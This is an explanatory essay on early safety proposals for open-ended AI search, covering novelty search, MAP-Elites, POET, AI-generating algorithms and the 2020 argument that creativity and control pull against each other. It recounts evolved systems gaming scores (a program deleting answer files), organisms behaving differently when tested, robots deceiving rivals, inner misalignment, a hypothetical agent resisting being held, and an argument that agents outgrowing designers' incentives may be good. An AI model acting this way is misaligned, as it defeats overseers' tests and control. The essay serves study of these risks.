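# Control and creativity in early safety proposals for open-ended AI, 2019–2024

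## What is open-ended search, and how does it differ from ordinary optimisation?

Open-ended search is computer search that aims to keep producing new and varied results, without a fixed end goal. These results, which researchers call artifacts, can be almost anything a computer can generate and test, such as robot controllers, obstacle courses, programs, images or texts. The idea developed in artificial life, the field that builds simulated worlds to study how life and complexity arise. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers began to take it up as a possible route to more general AI. Some of the people who build these systems have also written about the risks, mostly between 2019 and 2024. They worry that the methods are useful because they produce things nobody planned, which also makes it hard to guarantee that those things will be safe.

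Most machine learning uses what Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call directed search. The designer writes a formula for success, known as an objective function, and an optimiser adjusts the numbers inside a model to raise the score. Someone who wants a program that sorts photographs scores it on how many it sorts correctly, so the score closely matches what they want. In an open-ended search, the score can differ greatly from what the designer wants, because the designer sets up conditions and waits to see what they produce.

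Open-ended search is inspired by biological evolution. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes how each new organism creates new ways for others to live. Gazelles, for example, make it possible for cheetahs to live, and cheetahs do the same for the microbes inside them. Evolution produced the human mind without having intelligence as a goal.

Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, was an early attempt to produce open-ended evolution in a computer. Ray wrote one self-copying program by hand and let its descendants compete in a shared memory, with no goal beyond surviving and replicating. Parasites that lived off other programs evolved, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. But the arms race did not go on for ever. Lehman and Stanley (2011) note in *Abandoning Objectives* that Tierra and systems like it all eventually struggle to produce anything new. When a system is called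 "open-ended", the term usually describes what its builders hope it will do.

### Novelty search

Three years earlier, Lehman and Stanley (2008) had proposed a shortcut in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They rewarded novelty itself instead of simulating a world and hoping that novelty would follow, partly because a goal can mislead. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but achieves nothing, and you get out by pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards. Researchers use the term "stepping stone" for an intermediate result like this, which leads to a later result but often doesn't resemble it.

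Novelty search compares behaviours, meaning what a candidate does when it runs, and ignores the code or network weights underneath. There is a near-endless supply of weight settings that make a robot fall straight over, as Clune points out, and variety among those interests nobody. To score a candidate x, the algorithm finds the k earlier results whose behaviour lies closest to it and averages the distances:

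score(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest earlier result, d₂ the distance to the next nearest, and so on. The experimenter chooses both k and how to measure distance for the problem.

Suppose behaviours are points on a line, with earlier results at 0, 1 and 2, and each candidate's score is its average distance to its k = 2 nearest neighbours. A candidate at 5 is 3 away from the point at 2 and 4 away from the point at 1, so it scores (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5. A candidate at 1.5 is 0.5 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. The search is more likely to breed from the candidate at 5. A candidate whose score clears a threshold also joins a permanent archive of past results. With 5 in the archive, another candidate at exactly 5 would score only (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5, so a behaviour's score falls as it is repeated. The formula does not measure whether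 a result is good or could cause harm.

The first test put a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends that ran close to the goal. A robot's behaviour was defined as its final position, so two robots stuck in the same corner counted as behaving the same way. Lehman and Stanley ran one evolutionary algorithm with three ways of picking parents, 40 runs each. On the harder of their two mazes, selecting for closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 runs, selecting at random in 4, and selecting for novelty in 39.

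Novelty search did far better than goal-driven search on the harder maze, but the setup suits it. A small maze has a limited number of final positions and the goal is one of them, so a search that spreads out over those positions has a good chance of reaching it. On the easier maze, goal-driven search also succeeded every time, though it took about three times as many attempts. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search fits problems where the obvious score is misleading, behaviour is easy to describe, and the domain itself limits what can happen. They also acknowledge that it does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one.

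### MAP-Elites

Evolution favours better performance within any one way of life, so faster cheetahs replace slower ones. Quality-diversity methods copy this by looking for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains with the example of robot design. The user picks a measure of performance, say running speed, and some features to vary, say height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of niches, such as "tall and light" or "short and heavy". The algorithm then searches for the fastest robot in each niche.

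1. It generates a batch of random designs, simulates each one, and records its speed, height and weight.
2. It files each design in the niche where it belongs. If two designs land in the same niche, only the faster one stays.
3. It picks an occupied niche at random, copies the design there and makes a random change to the copy (a mutation).
4. It simulates the changed copy and measures it.
5. If the copy's niche is empty, or the design already there is slower, the copy moves in and any previous occupant goes in the bin. Back to step 3.

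The copy can belong to a different niche from its parent. Suppose the best tall, light robot runs at 2 metres per second and the best short, light one at 1. A mutation shortens the tall robot's legs, and the result runs at 1.5. An optimiser selecting only for speed would discard it because it is slower than its parent. MAP-Elites compares it with other short, light robots and keeps it because it is the fastest of them. Researchers call this goal switching. Clune compares it to the invention of the microwave oven, which came from radar research rather than an attempt to heat food faster.

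Mouret and Clune called their experimental data preliminary and planned to redo all the experiments, so the 2015 paper is better as a description of the algorithm than as proof of how well it performs. The algorithm also needs a large number of evaluations, which Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Part of the reason it needs so many is that it cannot go straight to a chosen niche. Countless blueprints yield a robot of a given height and weight, and nobody knows which ones do until they have been run in a simulator. This matters for safety because the algorithm can place a design in an unwanted niche only after producing and running it.

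### POET

The original versions of novelty search and MAP-Elites worked in a fixed world, and a robot can only find so many interesting things to do in one maze. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) lets the world change as well. The program evolves obstacle courses and pairs each one with its own simulated two-legged walker, controlled by a small neural network. It starts with a single pair, a flat course and a walker with random weights, then repeats three steps.

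The program makes a new course by randomly altering one that its walker can already handle, meaning one on which it scores 200 or more. The change might be a wider gap or a taller stump. The new course survives only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. A pass-or-fail test like this is called a minimal criterion. Among the courses that pass, the algorithm gives priority to the most novel.

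POET also trains every walker on its own course. This training is directed search, in which a walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling over. So POET still uses objectives, running many small, ordinary optimisations inside a larger process that has no final target.

The program periodically tests walkers on each other's courses. If a walker from another course does better than the course's current walker, a copy of the better one takes over. This lets a walker that learned something useful elsewhere replace one stuck in a bad habit. The program limits the number of active courses and drops the oldest ones when it reaches that limit.

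To test whether POET's indirect route mattered, Wang and colleagues took hard courses that POET had produced and trained new walkers on them directly with the same optimiser, five times per course. A course counted as solved at 230 points. On three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps, the best direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to shuffle forward and then stand still in front of the obstacle until time ran out, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. POET's own walkers passed 230 on all three. The comparison favours POET, since the test courses were ones it had already solved. But earlier work had found the optimiser competent on a milder version of the same task, and a control that built up to the hard courses gradually could not match POET either.

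POET was not very open-ended. A short list of numbers described each course (gap width, stump height, the size and number of steps, roughness), so POET could never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. Clune, who co-wrote the POET paper, makes this criticism himself. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up paper, reports that the original also still had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation.

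### From artificial life to machine learning

Machine learning researchers took up these methods partly because their field had begun to automate its own research. Ecoffet and colleagues point to algorithms that design neural networks and algorithms that learn how to learn. Software that does research faces the same problem as human researchers, who can't tell early on which ideas will succeed. Deep neural networks, for example, looked unpromising to much of the field for years. The supply of training data was another concern. Wang and colleagues expected suitable data to run short as tasks got harder, and a system that invents its own tasks generates its own data. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves already did this to some extent, but the rules of Go never change, so such a program won't learn to drive or write poetry however long it plays.

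Deciding what counts as interesting had long been a problem for open-ended search. A distance formula works well enough for final positions in a maze, but it is much harder to write one for stories or scientific ideas. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that learn from internet-scale data, can help in two ways. They can generate variations on an existing example, as random mutation does in MAP-Elites and POET. They can also judge which variations people would find new and interesting, because they have learned from so much human writing. (The paper defines open-endedness itself by reference to an observer, who must find the system's artifacts both novel and learnable.) However, the standard for "interesting" is then inside a very large model, where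 no one can read it as they could read a formula.

### Three kinds of safety problem

The safety concerns came largely from people who had invented the methods. Lehman co-developed novelty search and POET, Clune co-developed MAP-Elites and POET, and the two wrote the 2020 safety paper with Adrien Ecoffet, a colleague at Uber's AI lab. Ecoffet and colleagues borrowed their vocabulary from Ortega and Maini, who in 2018 had sorted AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner.

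A specification problem is a gap between the goal the designer had in mind and what the optimised agent goes on to do. Reward the vacuum for collecting dirt, and it might learn to puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt for ever. There is no bug here, and by its own measure the machine is doing superbly. (The walkers that froze in front of a gap look similar, but that was arguably a different failure: a walker that crossed would have scored far more, and the optimiser never got that far.)

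A robustness problem arises when the agent meets conditions that its training didn't cover. For example, a vacuum with no representation of fragility comes across a vase and breaks it. Assurance problems concern whether the people in charge can understand why the vacuum behaves as it does, and whether they can switch it off easily and safely when something goes wrong.

In the punctured bag example, the designer wrote down a goal and got it slightly wrong. Novelty search doesn't require the designer to write down a goal. Someone who wants robots to solve mazes, preferably without smashing into the walls, supplies a measure of the distance between the robots' final positions, which doesn't reflect whether they hit the walls.

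## What did the 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms warn of, and what did it ask researchers to do?

Soon after POET, Clune proposed a route to general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as people. Researchers would write an algorithm that learns how to produce general AI, instead of designing it themselves. He called this an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. He thought this route was the most likely to get there first, though he was very unsure, and he wanted more people to work on it. He also thought it was more dangerous, for reasons he gives late in the paper.

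Most of the field was on what Clune calls the manual path. Researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time, such as memory, attention and better ways of adjusting a network's weights, and someone must eventually combine them. Clune lists several dozen components and says the list is far from complete. People rarely discuss how to combine them. A component can work well with some parts and badly with others, and a machine with hundreds of interacting parts would be very hard to debug. Clune thinks combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme, while scientific careers reward small teams that publish a few papers a year.

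His case for the alternative is mostly historical. Programmers spent decades writing rules by hand for recognising objects in pictures. Then they designed visual features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the features too and recognised objects better. He expects the design of AI to move from hand design to learning in the same way. He also takes evolution as proof that this approach can work, though evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation.

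### The three pillars

An AI-GA would have to learn three things, which Clune calls pillars. One is the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its parts connect. By the time he wrote, an algorithm that searches for architectures had found the network with the best results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Another pillar is the learning algorithm. Researchers call work on it meta-learning, or learning to learn. One approach keeps a standard learning rule and searches for starting weights that let a network quickly learn any of a range of tasks. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. An outer algorithm sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed, and the network learns each new task through changes in its internal activity, using a learning rule that nobody wrote down.

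The remaining pillar is the supply of environments to learn in, which he considers the hardest and least studied. POET was a first step, and he and his colleagues had also tried Generative Teaching Networks, in which one network, the teacher, invents training examples and another, the student, learns from them. The researchers test the student on a real task, then trace its errors back through the learning process to improve the teacher. On handwritten digits, students learned four times faster from the invented examples than from real ones, even though the invented ones looked nothing like digits to people.

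In that setup, the teacher improves by making students better at reading digits. The open-ended version has no such target, so it needs another way to choose which environments to keep. Clune tentatively suggests rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do, and if, like POET's courses, it is neither too easy nor too hard. Neither condition involves people, and he leaves open how to keep the environments relevant to human life. He concedes that the result might be an intelligence we can't talk to, although he presumes that a truly general one could learn to communicate.

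### A sudden jump

Clune's greatest concern is that an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is, by definition, an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than its makers. Such a system would need the right components and enough computing power, so a researcher might set off rapid growth by adding the last missing component to a previously unremarkable system on the same hardware. They might not know which component had mattered until afterwards. Clune finds the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes to find new life far more conceivable with AI-GAs than on the manual path to AI.

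Clune thinks a jump in AI capability is unlikely soon and expects signs of much progress first, but he doesn't rule out a large, unexpected step. He has no example of such a step in a working system, so his argument rests on the idea of a threshold.

A gradual version is at least as easy to imagine. The search produces slightly better learners month after month, people get used to adapting them, and at some point one of them tries to deceive its makers and does it badly. The makers can then study it and fix the problem or stop. This is more reassuring, but it depends on the early attempts at deception being clumsy and on somebody looking for them.

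The contrast with the manual path has also aged. Clune wrote that no amount of computing power would make a program that generates text suddenly become sentient. Language models have since picked up a wide range of skills that nobody built in one by one, so unplanned abilities are not peculiar to AI-GAs. (Sentience is a separate matter, and a system doesn't need it to be dangerous.)

### Values shaped by competition

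Clune also worries that an AI-GA modeled on evolution might reproduce its competitiveness. Researchers could unintentionally end up with agents that are violent, jealous or deceitful because those traits helped them survive in a simulated world. If fierce competition were a faster way to general AI, or if people merely believed it was, some would be tempted to use it despite the risk.

AI safety researchers call a system a mesa-optimiser if it pursues its own goals because an outer search happened to produce it that way. They usually discuss mesa-optimisers as accidents of training, but an AI-GA is meant to produce a powerful inner optimiser, and its outer search selects for whatever survives or learns well. The 2020 safety paper bases its argument on the gap between the outer search's objective and the inner optimiser's goals.

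As evidence that searches surprise their designers, Clune cites *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). In some of the stories, the score was simply badly designed. GenProg, for example, repairs faulty software by mutating the code and favouring versions that pass more tests. In one experiment, it scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, one candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers.

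Another story is closer to what worries Clune. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to keep them from copying themselves any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while, then started to rise again.

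The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved not to copy when they received them, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying speeds along each family line, and removing in real time any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

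This story is evidence both for and against the idea that people would notice deception in time. Ofria noticed it because he could still see copying speeds outside the test, but if he had relied on the test alone, he would have seen nothing wrong.

Competition also produced behavior that looks very much like lying. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small wheeled robots with blue lights and scored them for finding food and avoiding poison, which looked alike from a distance. In some runs, once robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison, although deception was not part of the score.

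Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of these stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection, so it shows that such things happen but not how often. They suggest surveying researchers to find out. Most of the searches were directed by an explicit score, so they are better evidence about badly chosen scores than about open-ended search. Only the experimenters' time was at stake.

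The collection also includes welcome surprises, some from quality-diversity methods. One team used MAP-Elites to find fast ways for a six-legged robot to walk, with a niche for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the niche in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The search found a gait the team had thought impossible because it was not limited by the designers' assumptions, which is also how a program came to delete its answer files.

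### Black boxes and suffering

Clune thinks people understand a thing better when they have built it, so a system put together piece by piece should be easier to understand than one that emerged from a huge search. The teaching networks are a small example, since even their training data made no sense to people. But he qualifies this by noting that ordinary neural networks were already very hard to understand in 2019, and that as they grew larger, it might not matter that an AI-GA's product was harder still. This qualification seems right. He says safety depends on how well people understand powerful AI around the time they first create it, and that decades of careful study afterwards would come too late.

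His remaining concern is that artificial agents might suffer, which he expects many readers to dismiss as fantasy. Nobody knows how matter gives rise to feelings such as pain, and he sees no good reason to think that sufficiently complex artificial agents could never have them. If someone simulated a human brain and body down to the subatomic particles, he thinks the simulation would probably feel what the person feels. This thought experiment is a reasonable argument that suffering in a computer is possible, but it doesn't help us judge whether a small network steering a stick figure over obstacles feels anything.

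The risk specific to AI-GAs is that an algorithm modelled on evolution could repeat, in simulation, the enormous suffering that animals went through on the way to human intelligence. Clune asks whether that would be ethical if the suffering helped to produce AI, whether to ban research into such algorithms, and how to weigh the agents' suffering against the benefits to people. He doesn't answer these questions or propose a way to tell whether an agent suffers.

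### What Clune asked for

Clune makes his requests in a single paragraph. He calls it essential to invest in safety research specific to AI-GAs. AI-GA researchers, he says, need to communicate constantly with AI safety researchers to keep them informed, and ideally should do safety research themselves. He also says each AI-GA scientist must take precautions to try to ensure that the research is safe and that any AI it produces has values aligned with ours.

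Clune doesn't say what the precautions are. The paragraph contains no method of containment, no test for agents to pass, no sign that should make a researcher stop, and no limit on computing power. Elsewhere in the essay he mentions design choices that bear on safety, but he recommends them for other reasons. Keeping all environments inside a physics simulator, for instance, would narrow the search and make the resulting skills more relevant to our world. He also suggests giving the environment generator access to the internet, so that it could build tasks out of real images, textbooks and videos. He says this might make the resulting AI better at understanding people, but it would also connect what he describes as a possible runaway process to the outside world, and he doesn't discuss how to restrict that connection.

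### Why he published anyway

Clune asks why he should advertise a path that he thinks is more dangerous. He argues that technology has done more good than harm on balance, though he allows that this one could be an exception. He thinks society is better off knowing about the path so that it can prepare. If this is the fastest route to general AI, he finds it hard to imagine that society won't take it, because he struggles to think of a powerful technology that people could have invented and didn't. He adds that the decision to publish was difficult and that very intelligent people disagreed with it.

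The argument for discussing the dangers in order to prepare for them is sound but limited. POET was already public and anyone could read about evolution, so keeping quiet would have protected nobody.

The claim that people would do it anyway is weaker. Human cloning is a possible counterexample, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. But there was never as much money in cloning people as there is in capable AI, so the comparison is limited. The claim also depends on the uncertain assumption that AI-GAs are the fastest route. Simulating a world as rich as the one humans evolved in might take far too much computation. However, much of that richness came from other living things, and a simulation full of evolving agents would generate that part itself. Clune also said that very few scientists were pursuing AI-GAs in 2019, which was why he wrote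 the paper.

Even if the AI-GA path is inevitable, that only justifies telling people about the risks. It doesn't justify recruiting more researchers, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. Clune says that even a 1–5% chance of AI-GAs producing general AI first would warrant a corresponding share of research funding. He compares the dangers to a 1% chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid, which he says would warrant beginning to discuss prevention, but he sets no figure for safety spending.

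### A first attempt at specifics

Lehman (2019), a colleague at Uber's AI lab, went into more detail in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. He took five practical problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues had set out in 2016 and asked how each would arise if the AI had evolved. His running example is a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot goes wrong | Remedies that Lehman considers |
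|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It reaches its destination but knocks over a vase on the way | Have people choose which robots to breed from; penalise changes to the surroundings |
| Reward hacking | It scores for each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes | Human judgement or demonstrations in place of a fixed score |
| Scalable oversight | A person only glances at the room, so it hides the mess under a rug | A cheap model that predicts the careful verdict and picks which cases need a real one |
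| Safe exploration | It has to break a vase to learn not to | Human supervision during learning; a model that blocks unsafe actions; smaller mutations |
| Distributional shift | It meets a situation that its training never included | Ask a person, or hand over to a controller already known to be safe |

These possible remedies come from neighbouring fields, and Lehman reports no experiments with them. He explains that his own field had rarely needed any because researchers usually build simulated worlds that contain only the task. A robot in a bare maze, for example, has no vase to break. When a score rewards the wrong behaviour, researchers fix it and run the search again, and the failure seldom reaches a published paper. As a result, the field had little practice with the problems it would face outside the simulator.

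For nearly every problem, one suggested remedy is to let people take part in the breeding. But people tire of the monotony of breeding robots by hand, so Lehman wants models that learn to imitate their choices. He also suspects that safe exploration may be impossible without some form of human oversight. An agent can only learn what is unsafe from an accurate model of the world that recognises catastrophes, from examples covering every kind of danger, or from a supervisor who steps in, and all of these need either people or a great deal of human knowledge.

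He also thinks diversity-seeking search could help with safety. One such search had already produced, in a single run, a varied set of images that reliably fooled an image-recognition network. He suggests that POET's obstacle courses could be used to test finished robot controllers.

Lehman is less sure what to recommend for open-ended systems. The long-term safety proposals then popular in machine learning assumed a system optimising an explicit objective. He says it is unclear whether they apply to AI produced by a divergent creative process, and that if they don't, researchers should develop new ones.

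Clune's hope that AI-GA researchers would do safety research themselves came partly true, at least within his own circle. Lehman's paper came out of the same lab, and in 2020 he, Clune and Ecoffet took up the question it had left open. Contact between the fields is harder to trace. Clune's 2019 acknowledgements thank David Krueger, who had co-written a paper on aligning AI agents with their users' wishes, and Miles Brundage, who had written about responsible innovation in AI. In 2024, Clune and many others co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in the journal *Science*. That paper is a warning about advanced AI in general, though, whereas in 2019 he had called safety research on AI-GAs in particular essential.

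## Why did the 2020 paper argue that creativity and control pull against each other?

Ecoffet and colleagues presented their paper at the 2020 Conference on Artificial Life. Much of the field had spent years trying to build simulated worlds that would surprise their makers, while AI safety researchers wanted predictable systems. Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They doubted it, because a designer has only loose control over what such a search produces. They also argued that tight control might not even be desirable. Biological evolution, the one open-ended search known to have produced general intelligence, produced humans who no longer put reproduction first, and most people are glad of that.

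### Three levels of objectives

The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the search, such as a solution to a practical problem, a better understanding of open-endedness, or general AI. Ecoffet and colleagues count safety as part of it even when nobody mentions it, since someone trying to build general AI presumably doesn't want to hurt anyone.

Explicit incentives are the selection pressure that the designer writes into the algorithm. Agent incentives are what an agent produced by the search ends up pursuing, and they arise only when the agent can itself learn. Hunger is a human example of an agent incentive. It pushed our ancestors to eat when food was scarce, which helped them survive and have children. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation.

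A gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is a specification problem. A gap between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives is a robustness problem if it appears when the agent meets conditions unlike those in its training. The second gap also makes assurance harder, because people then have to work out what the agent is pursuing and whether it is indifferent to being switched off.

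Part of this scheme comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is about machine learning in general. In the paper's terms, the base objective is the criterion that training optimises, and the mesa-objective is the goal that a trained system may itself pursue. The outer alignment problem is getting the base objective to match the programmers' intentions, and the inner alignment problem is getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective.

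In the paper's example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things would give the same scores throughout training, so no one could tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might walk competently to the red objects.

### A walking robot at each level

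Suppose a designer wants robots that can walk safely around people's homes, over rugs, toys and steps. That is the ideal objective. The designer builds a search on the pattern of POET, the program that evolved obstacle courses together with two-legged walkers. Wang and colleagues scored each walker at every moment like this:

reward = 130 × (movement forward) − 5 × (change in the body's tilt) − 0.00035 × (force applied by the motors)

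A fall brings the 100-point penalty and ends the run. The formula has no penalty for damage because nothing on POET's courses can break, so suppose the designer adds some glass bottles. One walker lifts its feet over them. It earns 260 points for moving forward and loses 14 for applying 40,000 units of force, for a total of 246. Another covers the same distance by kicking through the bottles. It loses only 7 points for applying 20,000 units of force, for a total of 253. (The numbers are invented, and the tilt penalty is left out.) Both pass POET's mark of 230 for a solved course, but the walker that smashes the bottles scores higher.

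A designer who notices this can add a penalty for broken glass to the walker's score. But the explicit incentives also include POET's rules for admitting and dropping courses, and none of those rules describes a home. The designer is betting that a varied supply of courses, each a little beyond what the walkers can do, will eventually produce a gait that copes with a kitchen floor. If most of the novel courses just have wider gaps, the search will produce walkers that excel at jumping, which few people would want near a small child.

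POET itself has no agent incentives. Each walker is a small network with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and four outputs, and its weights stay fixed while it walks. Hubinger and colleagues would say that such a system has been optimised but isn't an optimiser. They compare it to a bottle cap, which a person designed to keep water in but which doesn't run any search of its own.

To reach the level of agent incentives, the designer would have to replace these walkers with ones that learn as they go, such as the recurrent networks Clune described. Suppose the search favours walkers that master an unfamiliar course quickly. Such a walker needs an internal signal of whether its last adjustment helped. Faster walkers score better on every training course, so a signal that rises with speed would work well. In a kitchen, the same walker would keep adjusting its gait to go faster, even with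 a person in the way. Anyone who held it still would lower the signal, so it might also learn to wriggle free, although the designer never rewarded resistance and the training scores looked excellent.

Nobody has reported this behaviour in a POET-like system. The example only shows that fixing the score for broken bottles would not change the gap between the score and the walker's own signal.

### Setting the rules instead of describing the product

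In directed search, such as the program that sorts photographs, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of what the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the explicit incentives of an open-ended search as more like a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces will eventually produce something useful, perhaps among many other things. They call this indirectness and consider it one of the larger challenges for safety. They compare the designer to an economic regulator, a research funder or the creator of a multiplayer online game. A regulator who wants cheap, edible bread sets hygiene rules and breaks up cartels, but leaves the recipe to the bakers.

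The comparison shows how hard it is to trace a bad result to its cause. When a direct score goes wrong, the designer can often see what to change. Lehman gives the example of Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving forward. His early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over in the right direction, and the flaw in that score is fairly clear. But if the household search produces champion jumpers, the fault might lie in the walker's score, the limits on difficulty, the preference for novel courses or the accident of which course appeared early on. Changing any of these alters everything that follows, and the designer may need another full run to see the effect.

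The comparison is also less apt because bakers have wants of their own before anyone regulates them. Lehman recounts that when the French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails, hoping to exterminate the rats, some people started farming rats. The officials could have predicted this by considering that people already wanted money. An open-ended search that produces learning agents also shapes what the agents want, so the designer has to write the rules without knowing what those wants will be.

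The Hanoi case and Sims's toppling creatures are also evidence that a direct incentive can fail badly. The officials paid for something very close to what they wanted, and Sims rewarded exactly what he wanted. Indirect incentives therefore add to a difficulty that directed search already has.

An open-ended search does have the advantage of usually yielding many candidates, so a designer who dislikes the jumpers can discard them and keep a walker. How much this helps depends on the tests. Charles Ofria's digital organisms held back while he was measuring them and copied themselves quickly afterwards, so they would have passed a simple inspection.

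### Evolution as a success story

Ecoffet and colleagues analyse biological evolution as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence, because that is what AI-GA researchers want from their searches. Evolution's only explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, yet it produced human intelligence. Human incentives then diverged from reproduction. Sexual desire, for example, used to lead fairly reliably to children, but people now use birth control.

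AI safety researchers usually treat human evolution as a cautionary tale. The essay *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes the common version of the argument. Evolution is the only process known to have created general intelligence, and the minds it created didn't adopt its target, so on this argument nobody should expect alignment by default. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the inner alignment problem, with the decision not to have children as a possible example. They add that they don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny, and that its main purpose is to explain the concepts and, to some extent, to prove that such a mismatch can exist.

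Ecoffet and colleagues think the mismatch turned out well. Reason first helped people survive, and people then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether they were worth following. They built cultures and institutions with other aims. Love, justice, creativity and intellectual life would look inefficient to someone who ran society purely to maximise births. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from humanity having escaped the explicit incentives of the search that made it.

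This conflicts with a standard way of thinking about AI risk. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the planet's resources to do it. The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's capability and its goals are independent, so an extremely capable agent could pursue something pointless. Ecoffet and colleagues grant that the thesis has relatively strong philosophical support. The usual conclusion is that designers must get the objective right, because the system will stick to it.

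But if the explicit incentives are only an indirect proxy for what the designer wants, an agent that sticks to them is pursuing the wrong goal, and the designer might prefer it to outgrow them. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore conclude that open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with the top-down safety approach of aligning an AI's incentives with ours.

### Who is judging?

The problem with this argument is that humans are both the products of the search and the judges of its outcome. Any creature that came to pursue its own ends would probably approve of having done so. If evolution had produced an intelligent species that cared above all about stacking stones, its philosophers could write that nearly everything worthwhile came from rising above mere reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues can call the human case a success because they assign evolution an ideal objective, beneficial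 intelligence, that humans came up with long afterwards.

Evolution took a few billion years to produce humans, an extremely capable agent that invented contraception. A designer who had set up evolution to get reproduction would see that as a loss of control. People who build AI are in that designer's position, and they would be depending on the agent's new goals happening to suit them.

The essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* takes the designer's side. Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. People value some things connected with it, such as their children, but they regularly trade fitness off against other things. The essay argues that if an AI cared about goodness only the way people care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

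*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that evolution lost control of humans, arguing that intelligence enormously increased the species' success by evolution's own measure. It adds that if intelligent species commonly went off course, there should be traces of them, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants, and there are none. This is a fair point about the record so far. But human-level intelligence is known to have arisen only once, so there may be no ruins because no other species could build cities. Effective contraception is also very recent, and a designer would want to know its long-term effects.

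Another objection concerns the word "incentive". *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution technically didn't optimise humans for genetic fitness, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't a goal. If so, using birth control doesn't defy any goal. One commenter on that essay accepted most of its facts about evolution but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. That seems right for the present purpose, because hunger and desire produced more children in the conditions that shaped them than they do now, whatever one calls the process.

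Moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, might still justify the optimistic reading. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if it is true, a search may be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgments as people. They also note that philosophers dispute moral realism. Even if it is true, an agent could work out what is right and not care, a possibility the orthogonality thesis leaves open.

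A narrower version of the argument holds up better. When explicit incentives are flawed, an agent that departs from them may end up either closer to the ideal objective or further from it. For example, a household robot whose score rewards only forward movement gets closer if it stops for a toddler, but further away if it comes to pursue speed for its own sake. The human case shows, at most, that good departures are possible, not how common they are. A designer who relies on one is hoping that the agent's failure to follow its incentives will make up for the flaws in them.

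### The two societies

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the general tension with two imaginary societies, each trying to develop a particular technology. In one, researchers study whatever makes them curious and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and limits what they may tell each other. The agency's restrictions seem likely to greatly impair progress, while the free society would publish everything, including better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons.

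The comparison makes it plausible that both control and the lack of it have drawbacks, but it is weak evidence. Both societies are extremes, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer no data on where between them the drawbacks grow. They say the metaphor is meant to show how unclear it is how to design a system of innovation that gives the most benefit for the least risk.

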